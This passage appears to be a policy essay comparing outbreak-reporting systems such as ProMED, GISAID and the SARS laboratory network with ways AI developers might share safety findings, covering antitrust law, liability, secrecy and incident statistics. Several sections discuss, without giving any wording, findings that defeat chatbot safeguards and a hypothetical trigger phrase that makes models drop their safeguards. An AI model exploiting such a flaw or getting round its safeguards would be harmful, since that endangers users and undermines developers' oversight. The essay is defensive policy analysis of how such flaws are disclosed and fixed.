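|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED | Anyone, if a moderator accepts the report | On average 18 days before WHO's public notice | Answers from other doctors; possible punishment, which confidentiality makes less likely | Anyone until 2023; full access now costs money | Moderators and the list's owner |
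| SARS laboratories | Each member, to the other members | Daily | Rivals' results; risk of scooping | Members, for the joint search only | The laboratory that produced the data |
| IHR | Governments, though WHO may use other sources | Within 24 hours of a government's assessment | Outside help; lost trade and travel | WHO, which can inform other states under certain conditions | A government can delay it, but WHO can publish what it knows |
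| Influenza samples | Governments | Indonesia sent almost nothing for about a year | No assured vaccine before 2011, a claim on a reserve since | Laboratories and companies that accept a contract | The government that holds the samples |
| GISAID | The laboratory with the sequence | Median of 74 days from sample to database for influenza in 2019 | Credit; some risk of scooping | Registered users, who may not redistribute it | GISAID |
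| Ebola and Zika | Laboratories, often with a ministry's permission | From days to many months | A journal will still consider the paper, but a competitor may publish first | Anyone, once it is in an open database | Ministries and contract partners |
| SARS-CoV-2 genome | Officially, only laboratories with permission | 14 days after a laboratory first submitted a nearly complete genome | Scientific credit; Zhang's laboratory had to close | Anyone | China's National Health Commission |

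In most of these cases, the finding spread quickly once somebody decided to release it. The longest delays came before that decision, while a ministry considered a request, a sample sat in a freezer or a laboratory waited for permission. The people who knew first often lacked the authority to speak or had something to lose by doing so.

The cases differ most in how much control the releaser kept. Anyone could use a ProMED post or Zhang's genome almost as they liked, and no government could easily withdraw it. GISAID and the influenza contracts offered contributors more in return, but also gave someone the power to cut users off. AI developers face a similar choice, with different stakes.

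### Credit for scientists, liability for companies

GISAID offers scientists credit for sharing, but an AI company that discloses a failure may prefer not to have its name connected with it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) points out that the organisation that shares an incident bears most of the downsides of sharing it. Developers therefore have reason to report mostly good news, and a contract that guaranteed them credit would do little to change that.

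This is a strong objection to copying GISAID, but a company is more like a country that reports an outbreak than like a scientist with a sequence. Countries seem to respond to rewards, as African governments did when subsidised meningitis vaccine became available. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it from others. Those developers would get reports on risks, incidents and safeguards, while details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments. The SARS laboratories had a similar arrangement, in which each member shared its secrets with all the others.

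Reciprocity, where only those who contribute findings receive them, suits detailed results better than urgent alerts. An AI developer outside a sharing scheme may go on running a system with a dangerous flaw, and the developers with the least to contribute may be the ones that most need a warning. Being outside the network did less harm in the case of the SARS laboratories, because a virologist who wasn't a member lost a chance to help.

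Anonymity could also make sharing less risky. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. ProMED did much the same for the Indonesian veterinarian who reported bird flu. But so few companies build the most capable models that competitors might guess which one had sent a report.

Credit matters more to people outside the AI companies. Like a virologist, a university researcher who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards wants recognition and can be scooped. If a reporting system recorded who found a flaw and when, that researcher would have a reason to use it instead of posting on social media.

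Few people seem to oppose sharing in principle. In a guide to AI incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 49 of 51 respondents agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another. Yet Stein-Perlman and colleagues knew of no major developer with an incident reporting policy. Developers have since made the Forum's agreement, but the gap between the survey responses and what developers did suggests that another declaration of support would achieve little.

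### Findings that help attackers

Most people who download a coronavirus sequence can do something useful with it and have no way to do harm. But an attacker can immediately use wording that makes a chatbot give forbidden instructions. Stein-Perlman and colleagues warn against sharing active threats before anyone has fixed them, and add that some incident reports could help developers pursue dangerous capabilities. Open release worked well for Zhang's genome, but it would be a poor default for findings like these.

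A warning can leave out the details an attacker would need. ProMED's first post on SARS gave no laboratory result, but doctors who read it knew to look for unusual pneumonia. An AI developer could announce that a certain kind of request defeats a common safeguard, give the exact wording only to security staff at other companies, and publish it after those companies have fixed the problem. Even the short announcement carries some risk, because attackers would learn that the wording was worth looking for.

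GISAID's access rules would protect hazardous details poorly. Registration identifies account holders but doesn't ensure that only they log in, and GISAID alleges that one user's password reached another laboratory. A scientist whose sequence leaks may lose the chance to publish a paper on it, but a leaked attack can spread to thousands of people within hours. The SARS network of thirteen laboratories is a better model for sharing such details because a small group is easier to vet and monitor.

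Publishing after repairs also assumes that somebody can make them. Deepfake software makes false but realistic images and recordings of people. Abraham and colleagues describe how developers had copied it thousands of times before any authority tried to control it, and nobody could recall those copies. Open-weight models have the same problem, because a developer can release a safer version but people who have already downloaded the old one can keep it.

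Some findings also fit more than one category. Kolt and colleagues admit that a technique for making a model behave as intended can be both a safeguard and a new capability. Under their scheme, competitors should see safeguards but not commercially sensitive details of development. A sharing body would therefore need people who can quickly decide which rule applies, much as ProMED's moderators quickly decide how to handle outbreak reports.

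### Checking a finding about an unreleased model

When Zhang's sequence of the virus's genome was published, Supaporn's laboratory in Bangkok could compare it with virus from its own patient. If a developer reports that its unreleased model can break into computer systems, outsiders have no copy of the model to test. They must either trust the developer or get access to the model.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that they tested only publicly released models, so the tests could not have caught a danger before release. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could check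 an internal finding without the company handing its model to a competitor, but they would need to be free to choose what to examine. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI limited the period they were to study.

Viruses and AI differ less than this comparison suggests. WHO could not check Tanzania's claim that it had no Ebola, because the government withheld the test results. Many AI findings can be checked without access to one particular model. A company that hears of a way around a safeguard can try it on its own system, and one that hears of a flaw in a training method can look for signs of it in models it has already trained. Secrecy hinders checking most when a developer makes a claim about what a single unreleased model can do.

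### What competition law restricts

The SARS laboratories competed mainly over papers and discoveries. AI developers compete for customers, so they also have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output without weighing any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which asks whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

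Felstead thinks that exchanges of incident reports and joint safety tests would probably survive a legal challenge. The legal risk is greater if companies also exchange release dates, prices or business plans. Access to an unreleased model can create the same risk, because a competitor could work out what its rival plans to sell. A sharing agreement can reduce this risk by limiting what members send and how they may use it, as the Forum's agreement does.

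A dangerous finding may call for more than a warning, however. Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should hear about it and pause work on similar models. Felstead analyses their four versions:

- **Independent decisions.** Each company decides for itself whether to pause, which raises little concern under competition law.
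- **A contract among developers.** The companies promise one another to pause, and a court could treat this as an illegal restriction of output.
- **A shared auditor.** Each company promises an outside auditor that it will pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. This gives the companies a better defence, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.
- **A legal requirement.** A pause that the law requires does not break competition law.

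According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion in a comparable case. The carmakers had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI developer can therefore share a finding with fairly little risk, but should be much more careful about promising what it will do next.

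Legal doubt may still make companies share less. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information about "adversarial distillation", in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy of it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the companies were unsure how much the law let them share. Just Security treats distillation as evidence that competition law deters useful cooperation. The example is imperfect because the companies shared anyway, and because copying threatens their revenue, which gives them an unusually strong reason to cooperate. But a company with less to gain might not have shared.

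American officials have mostly played down the problem. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies to discuss their concerns with him. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. In a 2014 statement, the government had already reassured companies that they could properly share technical information about cyberattacks.

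AI companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said its talks with Anthropic and Google did not require one. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver.

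Ferguson and Gomez have good reason to worry about an exemption that lets large companies coordinate their products. An exemption limited to technical findings would carry less of that risk. It would also offer protection that friendly statements from officials cannot, since those statements don't stop private claimants from suing or bind a later administration. Formal opinions from the agencies often take months, Just Security notes, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

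Congress has considered such a measure. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed protecting companies that share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Felstead favours a similar approach, based on the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That exemption will expire with the 2015 law on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

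The agencies could also act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and on 23 February 2026 they asked for comments on possible replacements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

### Punishment of early reporters

South Africa lost flights and bookings within days of announcing Omicron. An AI company that reports a failure may likewise lose customers, face lawsuits and draw scrutiny from regulators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear these consequences, so it wants clearer protection for companies that share.

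Protection for reporting is harder to justify for a company than for a country. South Africa did not create Omicron, but an AI developer builds the system that fails and chooses how to test it. If a company could escape all liability by reporting, it would have less reason to be careful. The people it harmed might also lose their legal claims.

A law could protect people for reporting an incident without excusing the conduct that led to it. Shrishak (2023), whom Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, proposes limited immunity from fines for people who report near misses. A third party would give them a receipt before removing their names. Immunity is easiest to defend for near misses because nobody was harmed, so no victim loses compensation. Abraham and colleagues also suggest legal protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

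In an invented example, reporting a near miss costs a company $10 million in lost business, and getting caught hiding it costs $40 million. Staying silent is then cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below one quarter. If confidentiality cuts the cost of reporting to $4 million, that threshold falls to one tenth. Confidentiality would therefore increase reporting most among companies that put their chance of getting caught between one tenth and one quarter, and would do little among those almost certain that nobody would find out.

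Individuals who share findings need protection, as companies do. Zhang let a colleague release the genome without official permission, and his laboratory had to close the next day. An AI company employee who discloses a flaw without approval could lose their job. Abraham and colleagues propose regional AI safety centres with anonymous channels for whistleblowers, which such an employee could use instead of going to the press.

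### Secrecy for national security

Governments can gain influence over AI developers' findings by buying their products, even where developers need no permission to publish. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill that would require large AI suppliers to notify the US Defense Department within 72 hours of an acute national security risk. The secretary of defense would then have seven days to inform the congressional armed services committees. The article mentions no duty to warn other developers, so a competitor with the same weakness might not learn of it.

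Officials would have a better argument for secrecy about some AI findings than China had about the virus's genome. Nobody could catch the virus from its genetic sequence, and laboratories needed the sequence to make tests. A written account of how a model breaks into hospital computers could help someone break into them. But a government could also cite that danger when it really wants to use the capability itself or avoid embarrassing a supplier, and outsiders who can't see the finding would have little chance of detecting the excuse.

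Governments can reduce this problem by separating the warning from the details. A cyber security agency could tell every developer which weakness to test for while keeping the attack method secret. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agencies specialising in cyber or biological security may be the best recipients for findings in their fields, provided they can understand and protect the information.

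A single government might also struggle to keep a widespread flaw secret for long. By January 2020 several laboratories had the coronavirus genome, and one release ended the secrecy. AI developers in different countries may likewise find the same flaw if they use similar methods. They are less likely to find a capability that appears only in another company's unreleased model.

### Counting AI incidents as health agencies count disease

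Abraham and colleagues apply a different part of public health to AI. When case counts are incomplete, health agencies can still judge which phase an epidemic has reached. The researchers define six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents increase faster than use of the system.
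4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** incidents continue at a steady, high rate.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** controls work well and few incidents occur.

A regulator might respond differently in each phase, only watching for early signs when incidents are rare but ordering audits or requiring reports when they are increasing rapidly.

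The team tested whether it could identify these phases from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press reports, and chose self-driving cars because California has a much better record to compare against. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and disclose how many miles their cars drive. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, compared with up to 22 collisions in the official reports.

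The researchers used the same rules to assign a phase to each month in both records. The phases matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3%). Based on how often each phase appeared in the two records, the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement, or about eight months.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two sets of labels achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

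κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.062 here, so the press-based phases matched those in the official record barely more than chance would predict. The monthly counts were not significantly correlated either, even when one series was shifted by up to six months to allow for late press reports.

Part of the mismatch was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California received at least one collision report every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, which is somewhat better than the eight or so matches expected by chance, but still poor. The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months rather than 85, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

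This form of kappa also counts a near miss as a full disagreement. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Weighting works for categories with a natural order, such as mild to severe harm. The six phases do not form such a scale, since the last carries less risk than those in the middle, so unweighted kappa is a reasonable choice.

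The result does not directly test voluntary reporting by AI companies, because journalists choose incidents that interest readers, whereas a company might choose those that are easy to explain or already public. But both leave out incidents for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a system is. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found similar problems in health care, where reliance on voluntary reports had left some incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and submissions from the public.

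Voluntary reports can still be valuable as alerts. A single report of a new flaw lets other developers test for it, even if similar flaws go unreported. But the number of reports is an unreliable measure of risk, so voluntary sharing is better suited to urgent warnings than to judging whether AI is becoming safer.

Even complete incident reports can't show whether the rate of harm is changing without a measure of use, as Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. Suppose a chatbot causes 10 harmful incidents in 1 million conversations one year and 20 in 4 million the next. The rate has halved even though the number of incidents has doubled. In the study of self-driving cars, the database's monthly count stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although chance could explain the decline. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*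 also estimates harm and use separately. It includes an "unclassifiable" category for when the data are too weak to show a trend.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can recover some of the information missing from the statistics. By reading individual incident reports, the team identified Cruise's entry into California in 2022 and its departure after an accident in 2023, both of which changed the level of risk. This is encouraging, but the test was not blind because the team had also analysed the official data. A stronger test would give the database to several experts who had not seen the California record and compare their conclusions.

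A study of deepfakes shows that even correctly diagnosing a problem may not lead to action. Uber stopped its self-driving operations after a fatal accident in 2018, and regulators knew which company to contact. Nobody had similar control over deepfake software. Public health authorities can also struggle to contain a disease, but they can usually act through hospitals and local officials. AI regulators will need a comparable way to act on systems that anyone can copy.

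### One finding, four routes

Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers a flaw in a training method that twelve developers use. Models trained this way drop their safeguards when a request contains a certain odd phrase. Anyone who knows the phrase can test for the flaw in minutes, or exploit it. Each developer needs three weeks to repair its models. The table gives times in days since the discovery.

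| Route | Who learns of the flaw, and when | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|
| Open list | All twelve developers, attackers and the press, on day 1 | The engineer's job; attacks before anyone has made repairs |
| Closed network of six developers | The other five members, on day 3 | A leak; a competitor that misuses the information |
| Registered-access database | Nine developers and 3,000 other users, from day 7 | A leak; another team publishing first |
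| Legal duty to report | The authority on day 3; all twelve developers on day 13, if it warns them | An investigation; a penalty if the report is late |

**Open list.** The engineer writes to the list without asking the company. A moderator checks with another specialist and publishes a request for information the next day. If the post includes the phrase, developers can test their models immediately, but attackers have three weeks to use it. If the moderator removes the phrase, developers know that the method may be unsafe but must write to the engineer to find out more. Withholding the engineer's name might protect them, though the company may guess who wrote the post.

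**Closed laboratory network.** The company's lawyers approve the message in three days, and the other five members receive the phrase and full test results. One member then reports that its model does not have the flaw, although it used the same method. Comparing its training data with the other members' could reveal the cause, much as negative tests helped the SARS laboratories rule out the wrong virus. The six developers outside the network hear nothing. If members also agree to delay their next products, they risk breaking competition law.

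The company spends a week writing up the result before uploading it to a registered-access database. Users must credit the company and may not pass the report on. Nine of the twelve developers, including the sender, have staff with accounts. The operator can see who downloaded the report but cannot undo the damage if one of the 3,000 other users leaks the phrase. The database would work better for a flaw that has been repaired, which researchers could study with less risk to the public.

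**Legal duty to report.** Under California's current definition, the company might not have to report, because nobody has suffered harm and the model has not deceived its developer. If a broader law required notice within 72 hours, the authority could receive the report on day 3, spend ten days checking it and then warn all twelve developers, including the six that the closed network missed. Reporting would put the company at less of a disadvantage, because every developer would have the same duty. But the authority could keep the finding secret, or lack staff who understand it.

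The company could combine these routes by sending the details to the network and the authority on day 3 and withholding the phrase from the public until everyone has made repairs. If the authority checks the report before passing it on, the last developers finish on day 34. If the authority instead gives the phrase to security staff at all twelve companies immediately, they finish by day 24. Sharing unchecked reports would sometimes cause false alarms, but the test takes only minutes, and a real flaw would be open to attack for ten fewer days.
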